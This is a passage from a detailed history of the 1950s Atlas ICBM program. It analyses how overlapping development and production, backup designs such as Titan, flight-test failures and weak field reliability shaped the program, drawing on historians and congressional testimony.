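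To save the 30 months, the managers have to make decisions before testing is finished. In month 24 they fix the dimensions of the launch pads, the size of the fuel tanks and the layout of the wiring, before any missile has flown. In month 30 they release the production drawings, a quarter of the way through the flight-test period. In month 42 they start teaching crews procedures that the last six months of testing may still change.

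Now suppose the factory builds 36 missiles at two a month, and a flight in month 42 reveals a faulty valve. The fault is already in 24 missiles, and the bases are three-quarters built. Under the second plan, it would be in none of the missiles for deployment, and no base would exist yet. The overlapped program still finishes first unless the repairs delay it by more than 30 months. This wide margin explains why a government in a hurry would accept a great deal of rework, but the repairs could still make the overlapped program much more expensive.

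The example also assumes that the flight tests end on schedule. If they run six months late, every later step in the second plan is delayed. In the overlapped plan, the missiles and bases are finished and the crews are nearly trained while testing continues, so managers must either leave them idle or put missiles on duty before knowing how well the missiles work. The Air Force faced that decision with Atlas, and many of its first deployed missiles were unreliable.

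### How much of the speed came from overlap

Foote thinks writers of the period gave overlap too much of the credit. He believes the key was the second recommendation on his list, a semi-autonomous organization with full responsibility. He warns that compressing a schedule without one only adds risk.

Foote's main evidence is a comparison with the Snark and Navaho cruise missiles. They came from the same military requirement as Atlas, and he follows Perry's study in considering their technology roughly as complex. Their managers also compressed schedules, but they did so after the programs were in trouble, while Schriever's office planned its overlap from the start. Snark finished six years late, and Navaho had slipped three years when the Air Force canceled it. Both programs remained under the normal command at Wright Field, where the responsible division was reorganized three times in five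 years. They also lacked backup designs for their riskiest parts.

The comparison shows that overlap wasn't enough on its own. It can't show that authority mattered more, because Atlas differed from the cruise missiles in several ways at once, with a stronger priority, backups, better-planned overlap and independent management. A missile program that had Schriever's authority but finished its tests before starting production would help separate the effects, but the Air Force never ran one.

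Authority cut one facility contract from 251 days to 43, saving almost seven months that would also have been saved in a sequential program. Priority also helped. According to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the highest national priority secured money for the missile before anyone had shown that it would work. A conventional program would have had to show results before asking for money.

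The record of Thor, the shorter-range missile that the Air Force deployed in Britain, suggests another explanation. Douglas Aircraft received the airframe contract in December 1955, and the first squadron was ready in June 1959. Air & Space Forces Magazine contrasts those three and a half years with a usual cycle of eight to ten years. Thor used the same authority and overlapping methods as Atlas. It also borrowed its engine, nose cone and guidance system from the Atlas program, so its builders faced fewer unknowns, which probably made the overlap safer as well as faster.

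### Whether an earlier start would have saved more

The other possible way to save time was to start sooner. Edmund Beard, one of the historians who blame the bomber generals, argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that the United States could have had the missile "considerably earlier". He considered the warhead's weight a false issue because lighter atomic weapons already looked feasible in 1948.

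Schwiebert, writing as an Air Force historian, also thought the country had lost precious years, but he spread the blame more widely, citing small budgets, a public tired of war, and scientists who didn't believe the missile would work. Maj. Gen. John Sessums told Schwiebert that he had urged a stronger program on a panel of the Air Force's scientific advisers in 1950. They laughed him out of the room and asked whether he was trying to sell a meteorite, because they expected any nose cone to burn up.

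Gainor disputes Beard's case on technical grounds. Lighter atomic bombs would have helped with the weight but lacked the power to make up for poor accuracy. Physicists did not find the design that made hydrogen bombs practical until 1951. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, an engineer at the government's Ames aeronautical laboratory in California, solved the heating problem by working out that a blunt nose would push most of the heat into the surrounding air. Schriever later told Congress that an ICBM designed in 1951 would have needed seven engines and weighed a million pounds, about four times as much as the Atlas that flew.

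But Gainor does find foot-dragging after 1951. Convair finished its first study in September 1951, and the officers in charge of research asked to speed up the work. The Air Staff in Washington held them back. The two sides did not agree on a development plan until 1953, and that plan was slow. So perhaps two years could have been saved, far less than Beard had in mind.

The Air Force could have used those two years more safely for some kinds of work than for others. If it had applied the full Atlas method in 1951, building the factory and bases while it developed the missile, it would have committed itself to the million-pound missile shortly before the hydrogen bomb and the blunt nose cone made that design obsolete. Work on guidance and on test rockets for the nose cone would have carried much less risk, because the program needed both whatever the missile's size.

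## Paying for a second design in case the first failed

Starting the factories and bases early made a failure more expensive but no less likely, so Schriever's office guarded against failure with parallel development. It funded alternatives to the parts it trusted least and, from 1955, a second complete missile, Titan.

### Backups for the parts

Schriever borrowed the policy from the Manhattan Project, whose managers had pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because they could not tell which would work. According to Foote, Schriever's office backed at least one alternative for each key technology that needed a big advance.

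Having a second design was most useful for guidance. The Air Force wanted the final Atlas to have inertial guidance, in which instruments on board measure the missile's acceleration and a computer works out its course without outside help, but this needed a great deal of research. Convair was already developing a system in which ground stations tracked the missile and steered it by radio. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the program kept the radio system going so that tests of the missile's other parts would not have to wait for inertial guidance.

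Jacob Neufeld (1990) records that the Air Force designed inertial guidance for the Atlas E and tested it on seven flights of the earlier D model, the first Atlas to go on alert. The older guidance system, which relied on ground stations, therefore let Atlas go on duty before the preferred inertial system was ready. But that reliance made it harder to spread the early missiles out against a surprise attack.

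The program's guidelines called for a second contractor for the booster engines. For the nose cone, General Electric developed the Mark 3 for Atlas, while the Avco Corporation developed the Mark 4 as a backup (Stumpf 2025, *Journal of the Air Force Historical Foundation*). The final versions of both relied on ablation, in which the outer layer wears away, carrying heat with it. The backup therefore protected the program against a bad material at one company, but not against a flaw in ablation itself. Avco's work was useful even though General Electric's nose cone succeeded. The Mark 4 became Titan's main re-entry vehicle, and the laboratory that developed its material went on to make materials for Minuteman, a later ICBM.

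Having a second company at work on the same part protects a missile program if the first company fails. Neufeld, in a passage that Acquisition Talk reprints, also counts hiring separate companies for guidance, propulsion, nose cone and airframe as insurance against any one of them failing. But a missile needs all four parts, so dividing the work among four companies does not provide that protection.

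### Where Titan came from

Atlas's airframe caused the most worry. According to the National Park Service, skeptics feared that the missile's thin, pressurized tank would buckle when the engines first fired. In July 1954 the Air Force's scientific advisers recommended developing an alternative missile with a more conventional structure.

The alternative had a sturdier, heavier airframe, so it had to save weight some other way. Atlas lit all its engines on the ground and dropped two of them on the way up, but it carried its whole tank to the end of powered flight. A two-stage missile drops its entire lower section, including the tanks. Its second engine then has to light at high altitude, which engineers had little experience with. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the Air Force had preferred Convair's Atlas arrangement because it expected that design to be ready sooner.

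Schriever's office formally proposed the second missile in March 1955, and the office of Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott approved it in late April. Gardner wanted to exempt it from an Eisenhower administration policy that steered new missile factories away from the coasts, where the aircraft companies were, but Neufeld reports that Talbott refused. The Glenn L. Martin Company won the airframe contract in October and built the missile at a plant in Denver. Many of the second contractors for Atlas parts moved to Titan, which made choosing suppliers easier but left Atlas with fewer alternatives.

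Historians disagree about whose idea the second design was. Johnson credits Schriever's office and Ramo-Wooldridge, while Hounshell, as Acquisition Talk summarizes him, credits Collbohm, who was following the RAND economist Armen Alchian. The magazine's 1964 account traces Titan to von Neumann's advisory committee and mentions a RAND report of about the same date that described a two-stage missile as feasible. These accounts may describe different steps in one process. The March 1955 proposal doesn't refute Hounshell, because who asked for the money is weak evidence of who had the idea.

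If Hounshell is right, the idea came from a critic of Schriever's methods. Alchian thought the Air Force should separate the decision to develop a weapon from the decision to buy it, and he first made this argument against principles that Schriever was promoting as a colonel planning future bombers. Collbohm had complained that Schriever's scientists were holding Atlas up with studies. Someone who trusted hardware tests more than paper analysis could easily hold both views.

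Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, describes how a small group of RAND economists under Burton Klein, with Collbohm's encouragement, then made case studies of how new weapons were developed. They concluded that nobody can specify a weapon well enough in advance to buy its production tools while it is still being designed. In *Fortune* magazine in 1958, Klein attacked the popular demand to eliminate "wasteful duplication" because he thought technical progress was too unpredictable to plan in detail. The Air Force tried several designs, as the RAND group wanted, but did not hold off on production.

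### What a second design adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each design has a 60 percent chance of working and that the designs succeed or fail independently. Two designs would both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one works is 84 percent. A third design would raise that chance to about 94 percent, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 24 from the second.

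Real designs are seldom independent, because the same wrong forecast or unsolved problem can make both fail. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of such a shared fault, and each design still has a 60 percent chance of working overall. Each must then work 75 percent of the time when the shared fault is absent. If their other failures are independent, both fail in about 6 percent of those cases (0.25 × 0.25), and at least one works in the other 94 percent. Since the shared fault is absent 80 percent of the time, the overall chance that at least one design works is 75 percent.

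If each design has a chance *p* of working, and there is a chance *s* of a shared fault that makes both fail, the chance that at least one works is 2*p* − *p*²/(1 − *s*).

| Chance of a shared fault | Chance that at least one of two designs works | Gain over one design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84% | 24 points |
| 10% | 80% | 20 points |
| 20% | 75% | 15 points |
| 30% | 69% | 9 points |
| 40% | 60% | none |

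Adding more designs does not reduce the risk of a shared fault. If that risk is 20 percent, even a hundred designs would leave a 20 percent chance that none works. Titan protected the Air Force well against the collapse of Atlas's tank, because its structure was different. It gave less protection against an error in a forecast that both missiles relied on, or against bad advice from Ramo-Wooldridge, which helped manage both.

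The same arithmetic applies to the choice between duplicating parts and duplicating whole missiles. If a missile needs four new parts and each has a 60 percent chance of working, all four work only 13 percent of the time. An independent backup for every part raises the chance for each to 84 percent and the chance for the missile to about 50 percent. With a second complete missile that shares nothing with the first, the chance that at least one works is only 24 percent. The comparison overstates the advantage of backup parts because it assumes that either version of a part will fit, and a heavier nose cone can force changes throughout the rocket. Still, it supports Robert Perry's conclusion, from his study of Air Force missiles for RAND, that deliberate parallel work on components and subsystems gave a greater assurance of success than any other policy.

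If the two designs are independent, the second is worth buying if it costs less than 24 percent of what a working missile is worth. A 20 percent chance of a shared fault lowers that limit to 15 percent. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, another RAND study, found the case for parallel development strongest when the advance is large, when nobody knows which alternative is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The ICBM of 1955 clearly met the first two conditions, but the third depended on whether the Air Force would stop at prototypes.

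### The cruise missiles that had no backups

Perry's main evidence was his comparison with Snark and Navaho, the two cruise missiles that ran late. Foote, who relies on Perry, says both were cancelled, although Snark served for four months in 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*.

Nobody paid for alternatives to the cruise missile's hardest parts, because it looked like a familiar machine that needed improving. The United States had experimented with small robot aircraft from 1917 to 1932, and during the Second World War it built more than 1,300 copies of the German V-1, a jet-powered flying bomb. When the hardest parts gave trouble, the managers had nothing to switch to and could only postpone the deadlines and spend more. Perry wrote that it was "virtually impossible to change the course of the program once it was underway".

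This is a believable account of how a program without backups gets stuck, and it is better evidence than the programs' final outcomes, which also reflect the ballistic missiles' advantages in priority, planning and management. Atlas, Thor and Titan shared contractors and parts, so they were not three separate successes. Although the cruise missiles lacked backups, Navaho's booster engines worked well enough to become the basis for those of Atlas. The Atlas tank held up in flight, and Neufeld calls the fear of its collapse unfounded, so Titan, the biggest backup, cannot explain why Atlas succeeded.

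### Whether Titan was a waste

Critics complained that Titan duplicated Atlas, doubling the basic cost of the ballistic missile effort while adding little to the country's defenses. Gardner had already argued, in earlier disputes over economizing, that parallel development insured against failure and saved time through competition.

The dispute became serious in 1956, when Donald Quarles, by then Secretary of the Air Force, proposed dropping one of the two missiles to save money. That September Schriever's office asked for $1.672 billion for fiscal year 1958. The Air Force Council, which advised the Chief of Staff, favored eliminating Titan. According to Neufeld, Schriever warned that this would delay Atlas because each program depended on the other's subsystem tests. The council agreed to give up forty Atlas missiles instead. By November the request was down to $1.335 billion, and Schriever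 had canceled an engine that North American was developing for Titan and cut back Titan's nose cone tests.

Schriever's answer saved Titan but weakened the case for it as insurance, because the more Atlas relied on Titan's tests, the more likely trouble in one program was to delay the other.

Titan's priority fell in the spending cuts of July 1957, even though it was the backup for Atlas, which had not yet flown successfully. In October, the day after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Secretary of Defense approved four squadrons of each missile.

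If the Atlas airframe had failed, Titan would have limited the delay, but the program would still have missed its original timetable. Titan first flew in February 1959, twenty months after Atlas, and the Air Force declared it operational in April 1962, two and a half years after the first Atlas missiles went on alert. Titan also had its own faults. In December 1960, a valve failed in the missile elevator at a California test site, and a Titan fell into its silo and exploded, damaging the site beyond economical repair.

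In early 1957, before either missile had flown, the Air Force decided to make Titan a separate weapon system. After Atlas flew successfully that December, the fear that had justified the backup was gone, and most of the remaining money would go toward a second deployed weapon. Titan's defenders then relied more on its other merits, such as its two stages and room for growth. The Warren Museum's *Titan I* says that a larger payload was a goal from the beginning, so these arguments were not simply made up afterwards.

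Titan did have room to grow, as predicted. The first version stayed on alert only from 1962 to 1965, but its successor, Titan II, carried a heavier warhead and used propellants that could stay in the missile, so crews could launch it from inside its silo. Titan II remained on alert until 1987. That was a good return on the second design, though it doesn't show that the Air Force needed to deploy the first version. Under the RAND economists' approach, the Air Force would have developed both missiles and then chosen between them.

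By 1958 Titan had a new role as the safe alternative to Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that was expected to be smaller and cheaper. Blasingame (1958), in *Rationale for Concurrent Development of Titan ICC Force and Minuteman System*, argued for keeping both, beginning with the point that Titan relied on well-developed and largely existing techniques. The memo was a set of talking points for briefings, so it gives only one side. Minuteman's advocates wanted the money that would go into a larger Titan force, but they lost the argument because officials thought the country should not abandon other promising missiles before a high-risk one had been shown to work. Minuteman's first flight, in February 1961, was a complete success and came fourteen months before the first Titan entered service.

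## What Atlas learned from its flight tests

The Air Force developed Titan in case Atlas had a basic flaw, such as a tank that buckled. Atlas turned out to have no such flaw, but it had many smaller ones in its valves, pumps and wiring, and Titan was little help in finding those. Schriever's engineers had to find them by testing, and quickly, because Convair was already building missiles and each month of delay put the same faults into more of them.

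### The four test rules

Because every flight used up a missile, the program could not fly enough missiles to prove reliability by counting successes. According to Johnson, Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers calculated that for half the missiles to work in war, 90 percent would have to work under ideal test conditions. Each subsystem could therefore fail only 2 or 3 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 2.5 percent takes about 120 consecutive flights without a failure.

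The program instead followed four rules, which Foote lists:

- No dead-end testing: test a component only in the form that the production missile will use.
- Test on the ground whenever possible.
- Test at the lowest possible level.
- Get as much as possible out of every flight.

The third rule led to a pyramid of tests. Suppliers tested each of the hundreds of thousands of parts. Subcontractors combined the parts into components and subsystems and tested those. Engineers then joined the subsystems into larger systems, checked them under simulated flight conditions, and, before any flight, fired the engines of the whole missile while it was tied down. Finding a faulty part in the first tests meant losing only that part instead of a missile. Bench tests could catch most faults. By Johnson's account, test organizations in the mid-1950s attributed two-thirds of rocket failures to electronic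 components such as vacuum tubes, wires and relays, and about 20 percent to mechanical problems, mainly hydraulic leaks.

Engineers used flight tests to study what they could not reproduce on the ground, such as how the subsystems affected one another in the air. Because each flight was expensive, they added extra tests to it. Some Thor missiles, for instance, carried equipment meant for Titan's guidance system.

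The X-17, a small rocket that Lockheed built only to test nose cones, was a justified exception to the first rule. The program could not test the nose cone in its production form because it did not yet know what that form should be. H. Julian Allen's calculations indicated that a blunt nose would survive re-entry, but nobody had flight data on when the air flowing over it would change from smooth to turbulent, and turbulent air transfers much more heat. Butz (1964), in *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering*, reports from interviews with two former Ramo-Wooldridge managers that this was the only research data they still needed, and that the X-17 supplied it.

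### From the A series to the D series

The earliest Atlas missiles had little more than an airframe, engines and an autopilot, and each later series added equipment. Apollo later adopted the opposite approach, all-up testing.

| Series | Flights | What it added | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, June 1957 to June 1958 | 8 | Airframe, two booster engines, autopilot | 3 |
| B, July 1958 to February 1959 | 10 | Central "sustainer" engine, boosters that drop away, working guidance, detachable nose cone | 6 |
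| C, December 1958 to August 1959 | 6 | Lighter parts, larger oxygen tank, longer booster burn | 3 |
| D, from April 1959 | About 40 | Full-power engines, the form the Air Force deployed | 68 percent |

The counts for the first three series come from a launch-by-launch history in Ward and Montgomery's *Modeling Unlikely Space-Booster Failures in Risk Calculations* (1996). The successes include two B missiles that lost steering late in flight but still delivered their nose cones close to the target. The D series figure comes from Johnson.

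The test series also overlapped. The first C missile flew before the last B, and five D missiles flew before the last C. Convair therefore had to settle much of the D design before it had all the test results meant to inform it.

### Overheating and a short circuit

The first Atlas, missile 4A, flew normally for 24.7 seconds on 11 June 1957. Then one engine lost its fuel supply, and the other failed about two seconds later. The missile tumbled as it climbed to 9,800 feet before the range safety officer blew it up. Its thin tank stayed in one piece while it tumbled, which was good evidence against the fear that such a tank would be too weak for flight, the fear that had led to Titan.

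Telemetry showed that hot exhaust had flowed back into the engine compartment, which had only a thin fiberglass shield. Convair proposed a stronger one of steel and fiberglass. The Air Force rejected it because it was heavy and would make the booster engines harder to drop on later models. The next missile, 6A, got only more instruments in the engine compartment and a helium vent to reduce the risk of fire. On 25 September its engines fell to 35 percent of normal power after about 32 seconds and soon shut down. The cause was again heat, which together with vibration had broken a regulator in the liquid oxygen supply.

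The Air Force now accepted a better shield. Convair also removed a skirt around the engines, turned an exhaust pipe outward, insulated the nozzles and replaced aluminum plumbing with steel. Missile 12A flew successfully on 17 December, twelve weeks after the second failure.

The ground tests should have given some warning, but the crews who fired the early missiles on a test stand near San Diego had already switched to steel plumbing because it was less likely to overheat. They were therefore testing a different missile from the one that would fly, which was the mistake the rule against dead-end testing was supposed to prevent.

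Atlas had steering problems in early 1958. The missile had two small vernier engines for fine control, and a sensor measured the angle of each one so that the autopilot could correct it. On 7 February missile 13A lost stability and broke up. On 20 February a vernier on missile 11A twice swung to its limit and returned to center. Soon all the engines were swinging from one limit to the other, and the missile broke apart about two minutes into the flight. Engineers concluded that air friction had heated the sensor's wiring until it short-circuited, which gave the autopilot a false reading. They added insulation and resistors and extended the covering around the nozzles. The next missile, 15A, did not have this problem, but it failed because of a pump.

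### A fault the program already knew about

The engines' turbopumps spun at nearly 10,000 revolutions per minute to force fuel and oxygen into the combustion chambers. Their bearings tended to work loose, and their oil foamed at high altitude. The Army, whose Jupiter missile used a similar engine, replaced the pumps in all its missiles and had no pump failures after December 1957.

After losing 15A in April 1958, the Air Force treated the foaming with a different oil and a change of pressure. It refused to install the new pumps, which would have taken about a month, for fear of delaying the tests. On 18 September a pump failed on missile 6B, which exploded 83 seconds after launch, and the Air Force agreed to install the new pumps. The first missile to have them, 9B, ran out of fuel early and fell some 850 miles short. One explanation is that the program had not taken the time to match the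 pumps to the engines, although the only possible causes Ward and Montgomery mention are the system that regulated propellant use and an error in filling the tanks.

Testing had revealed the fault, and a remedy existed, but the managers judged that they could not spare a month. They then lost a missile to the fault and probably some of the time they had tried to save.

### Five failures in a row

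In the first half of 1959, with bases under construction and crews in training, Atlas failed five times in succession.

| Date in 1959 | Missile | What happened | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 February | 5C | Exploded after 173 seconds | Fuel leak when the boosters dropped away |
| 18 March | 7C | Boosters shut down early and the missile lost stability | Electrical fault; guidance had also failed |
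| 14 April | 3D | Engine section tore off after 26 seconds | Oxygen valve that did not close at launch |
| 18 May | 7D | Exploded after 65 seconds | Stuck launcher pin that damaged the missile at liftoff |
| 6 June | 5D | Exploded after 159 seconds | Fuel leak when the boosters dropped away |

The last three failures were the first three flights of the D series, the model the Air Force was about to deploy. Butz places the fifth failure six months before the missile's scheduled operational date, but the first three Atlases went on alert less than five months after that failure.

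Butz quotes an industry official who said the Secretary of Defense called in Schriever and the contractors to discuss a solution to "our" problem. The wording matters because the program depended on contractors admitting faults promptly, which they would have been less willing to do if the Secretary had been looking for someone to punish. The official was describing his own side's experience five years later, so he may have remembered the meeting as friendlier than it was.

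Engineers modified the valve that was supposed to seal the fuel line when the boosters dropped away, along with the plumbing around it, the separation system and the launcher. No Atlas flew for 45 days, whereas gaps between flights during the run of failures had averaged less than four weeks. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics opened the hearings published as *Progress of Atlas and Polaris missiles* (1959) on 28 July, and that night a D missile succeeded for the first time. It was the second of four successful flights in a row.

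The failures also held up other programs. Trouble with the Atlas D and a shortage of launch pads delayed MIDAS, a satellite meant to give early warning of missile attack, by two months, according to a mid-1959 government status report later released by the NRO, the US spy satellite agency.

The five straight failures didn't mean that Atlas was getting worse, though they looked alarming. Half of the other 20 flights up to that point had succeeded. A missile with a 50 percent chance of success on each flight has about a 31 percent chance of failing five times in a row at some point in 25 flights. The five failures had four different causes, so no single defect explained them all.

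More troubling, missile 5D was lost to much the same leak that had destroyed 5C fifteen weeks earlier. Of the fifteen failures in the first 25 flights, at least four (6A, 11A, 6B and 5D) repeated a fault that had already destroyed a missile. Missile 11A flew only thirteen days after the earlier failure, which left engineers little chance to act, but in the other three cases they had at least fifteen weeks. Engineers usually diagnosed faults fast enough to keep up with the launches, but the program was slower to change the hardware.

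By 31 October, when the first missiles went on alert, the D model had flown eleven times, and six of those flights had gone roughly as planned. Butz notes that a new aircraft often made hundreds of development flights before it entered service.

### What made the failures useful

Most of the failures were obvious, and engineers could usually explain them from telemetry. Instruments also revealed faults on successful flights. Missile 4B completed its flight in August 1958, but it used 14 pounds more helium than normal while its boosters were firing, which alerted engineers to a problem in the system that pressurized the tanks.

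To see how far Atlas could fly, the program lightened Missile 13B by removing its main telemetry system. The missile went out of control about 100 seconds into its flight in January 1959. Engineers suspected overheating, but without that telemetry they never established the cause, and the program learned very little from the flight.

The test range contained most of the damage. Missiles flew out over the Atlantic without live warheads, and the safety officer could destroy one that strayed, but the launch pads were more exposed. In September 1959 a C missile exploded during an engine test and wrecked its pad, which was out of use for about six months. Two D missiles blew up on or just above their pads in March and April 1960 because of unstable combustion, after the program had tried a new way of starting the engines. By then the Air Force had Atlas missiles on alert. A few missiles also kept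 flying on the wrong heading, including one from the later E series that came down 215 miles to the side of its planned path in January 1961.

The failures cost little compared with the program as a whole. Encyclopedia Astronautica's entry on the *Atlas A* puts the cost of developing all the Atlas missiles at $2.23 billion and of building one at $1.8 million. At that price, the fifteen missiles lost in the first 25 flights cost $27 million, or a little over 1 percent of development. Test missiles probably cost more than the average, and the figure leaves out damage to the pads, but the program could have afforded several times as much. It could therefore tolerate a record like that of the A series, which the San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Atlas Takes Flight and Evens the Score* calls disappointing.

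Applying the lessons to missiles that already existed was harder. In July 1958 missile 3B went out of control because the motor of a gyroscope, which senses the missile's turning, was not running. Convair designed a detector that would prevent a launch if a gyroscope was not spinning properly. The program introduced these motion detectors in the C series but did not fully phase them in until 1961, and even then it missed a few missiles. In March 1963 a D missile launched from Vandenberg looped and broke up after 33 seconds. It still had the old gyroscopes without the detector, and a check of the other missiles at the base found two more like it.

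Flight tests also became less useful as the design improved. Of the thirteen failures Johnson counts in the D series, only two came from design flaws and two from engine problems, while four came from mistakes by personnel and five from random failures of parts. Correcting a design flaw protects every missile that receives the change, but a launch crew can make a new mistake on the next missile, and the same production line can turn out another bad part. Some failures happened because people had changed a missile on its way to the pad without recording the change, so the hardware no longer matched the drawings. The missiles on alert were exposed to the same problems and proved less reliable than the ones on the test range.

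## Why deployed Atlas missiles were unreliable, and how that was repaired

In September 1960 crews from the Strategic Air Command (SAC) were due to start launching Atlas missiles on their own. Convair had trained them at Vandenberg, and the Atlas D had been officially operational for a year. The first five launches that SAC directed all failed, according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down*.

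The historian Jacob Neufeld wrote that in that October "no deployed missile could be considered fully reliable" and that the chance of launching one was therefore zero. Walter Poole quotes him in *Adapting to Flexible Response* (2013), a Department of Defense history of weapons buying. The conclusion doesn't follow, since an unreliable missile can still work some of the time. It resembles a complaint SAC sent to Air Force headquarters the same month. Johnson recounts that SAC claimed "zero probability" of launching an Atlas and hitting a target with it, and asked for many more B-52 bombers. SAC's officers had a reason to put the matter strongly, because they feared that missiles would make their bombers obsolete.

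The five failures are better evidence. Five failures in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time if each launch had a 50 percent chance of success. By the usual 95 percent standard, the run suggests a true reliability of no more than 45 percent.

Estimates inside the program were a little higher. In April 1960 Col. Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, looked into the figure of nearly 80 percent that the Air Force had given Congress. He called it "optimistically inaccurate" and put the true figure at 56 percent. The Department of Defense history gives about 50 percent for Atlas and 66 percent for Titan.

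Some of the disagreement may have come from what people counted as success. In the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960), a speaker giving the users' view said that they also measured whether a missile launched within its designed reaction time. A test missile that lifted off two hours late and hit its target could count as a success on the range, but in a war it might have arrived too late.

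### What the generals told Congress

On 16 May 1961 a House subcommittee questioned the Air Force about missile reliability. *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961) records the hearing, and someone has handwritten the secret figures into the surviving copy.

Maj. Gen. Thomas Gerrity, who commanded the ballistic missile programs, reported that the Air Force had launched 231 Atlas, Titan, Thor and Minuteman missiles, with 159 complete successes, 34 partial successes and 38 failures. The success rate was 69 percent, or 84 percent counting partial successes.

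Gerald Ford, the future President, remembered an Air Force general forecasting about 50 percent several years earlier, and asked whether the forecast had gone up. Lt. Gen. Mark Bradley, the deputy chief of staff for materiel, said it had not, because the 231 were test launches under careful conditions and 50 percent was still about right for the missiles on their pads. Another member asked why missiles in the field should do worse when the Air Force was building on what it had learned. Bradley answered that a deployed missile brought together a pad design, test equipment, production equipment and SAC crews, while the test launches had been run by "people born with it and who grew up with it".

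SAC had 27 Atlas missiles at the time, and 22 were ready to fire. Gerrity said the 50 percent figure applied only to the missiles that were ready. So the country could expect about 11 of the 27 to reach their targets, or fewer if a Soviet attack destroyed some first. Planners could compensate by aiming several missiles at one target. If each of four missiles has a 50 percent chance of arriving, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one does, slightly better than a single missile at 90 percent. But this assumes that the missiles fail independently, which they would not if they shared a defect such as a bad valve.

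Reliability also differed among squadrons. Col. John Zoeckler, who spoke for the Atlas program, said that the contract for the Atlas F, the third deployed version, called for 85 percent reliability. He doubted that any Atlas would reach 90 percent without spending past the point of diminishing returns. Ford concluded that the early squadrons would stay less reliable than the later ones unless Congress paid to improve them. Zoeckler agreed, and added that the Air Force would have to weigh that expense against spending on other weapons.

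| Missile | Reliability expected at first | Reliability expected later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas in the field, 1961 | About 50% | Improvement possible through modification |
| Atlas F | 85% (contract goal) | Perhaps somewhat higher |
| Titan I | About 50% | About 70% by the sixth squadron |
| Titan II | 70–75% | 90% |

All rows except the first are forecasts by officers whose budgets the subcommittee was reviewing, and Titan II had not yet flown as a complete missile.

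### Multiplying reliabilities

The program aimed at 90 percent for the whole weapon system, including its ground equipment. Gerrity said the program chose that target because a higher one would have been too expensive and 80 percent would not have saved much.

Engineers then worked from the reliability of the whole missile down to that of its parts. A missile's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its essential parts, so each part must be much more reliable than the whole. Gerrity's chart gave targets for several subsystems, and the last row below shows the reliability the remaining parts would need to meet the overall target.

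| Subsystem | Required reliability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airframe | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Control | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Propulsion | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| Guidance, nose cone and the rest | 94.1% | 90.0% |

The propulsion figure is hard to read in the surviving copy and could be 87.4 percent. That value cannot be right, because the product of the first three subsystems' figures would then be only 86 percent, and including the remaining subsystems could not raise it to 90.

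The same chart gave targets for individual kinds of component, including 0.9987 for electrolytic capacitors, which store electric charge. If that target applied to each capacitor, 81 of them would use up the whole allowance for failure, since 0.9987 raised to the 81st power is 0.90. The target makes more sense for a group of capacitors, or for a missile that had very few.

The Atlas had some 40,000 parts. If all of them must work and they fail independently, each part needs a reliability of about 0.9999974 (0.9 to the power 1/40,000) for the missile to be 90 percent reliable.

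| Each part fails once in | Missile works |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 uses | 2% of the time |
| 58,000 uses | 50% |
| 100,000 uses | 67% |
| 380,000 uses | 90% |

Parts that work 99.99 percent of the time would therefore make an almost useless missile. Raising the missile's reliability from 50 to 90 percent requires making the average part six to seven times less likely to fail. The real requirement was looser, since a missile can survive the loss of some parts. But showing with 95 percent confidence that a part fails less than once in 380,000 uses still takes more than a million tests without a failure. Gerrity's remark that the program ran "literally millions of tests" on parts such as capacitors and resistors is consistent with this.

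The drop in reliability from the test range to the field is one more factor to multiply in. Dividing the 50 percent success rate in the field by the 69 percent rate in tests gives 0.72, so crews, ground equipment and field conditions caused the failure of roughly one in four launches that would have succeeded on the test range.

### Why missiles failed in the field

In November 1960 a board with members from SAC and the Air Force's development and supply commands blamed the missiles' unreliability on too little testing and training, and on weak control over quality and over changes to the missiles. The Department of Defense history also lists poor facilities and technical data.

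The crews had trouble partly because their instructions were not ready. The same history quotes George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, who told the National Security Council in January 1960 that the recent Titan failures all came from human causes, "lack of staff training, low competence, lack of adequate instructions". He was describing Martin's staff, who had helped develop Titan. SAC's crews knew Atlas much less well and were learning it while Convair was still changing it.

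Missile crews also had few ways to practice. Brig. Gen. Charles Terhune, Schriever's former technical director, explained in April 1960 that aircraft crews found faults by flying and had a strong motive to get them corrected because their lives depended on it. Missile crews had no such experience or motive, and he saw "even a tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up".

The second cause was that missiles did not match their drawings, partly because of the same kind of unrecorded changes that had spoiled some test flights. Other missiles lacked improvements that newer ones had. *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how this happened with the engines' turbopumps. In May 1958 the Air Force arranged for engines still in production to receive better bearing retainers but decided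 against modifying missiles already built. It then lost an Atlas and a Thor to pump failures. The auditors thought the Air Force could have avoided both losses without disrupting the tests, though its managers had feared a delay.

GAO complained that the Air Force had withheld basic records, including its own progress reviews, so GAO's account is incomplete. It still agrees better with the flight record than Gerrity's testimony to the subcommittee does. When a member asked whether studying failures had definitely prevented new ones from the same cause, Gerrity said yes, but several Atlas test missiles had been lost to faults that had already destroyed earlier ones.

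Ground equipment was the third cause. Gerrity first guessed that it had accounted for as many as half the failures in some phases, then settled on about a quarter for the program as a whole. The estimated cost of Atlas ground equipment for fiscal year 1961 rose from $367.2 million to $606.6 million. Changes in the planned force, mainly larger squadrons, accounted for $113.4 million of the increase. Another $96 million went to installation and checkout, technical data and the equipment itself, and $30 million to work that the Air Force had moved from the factory to the launch sites.

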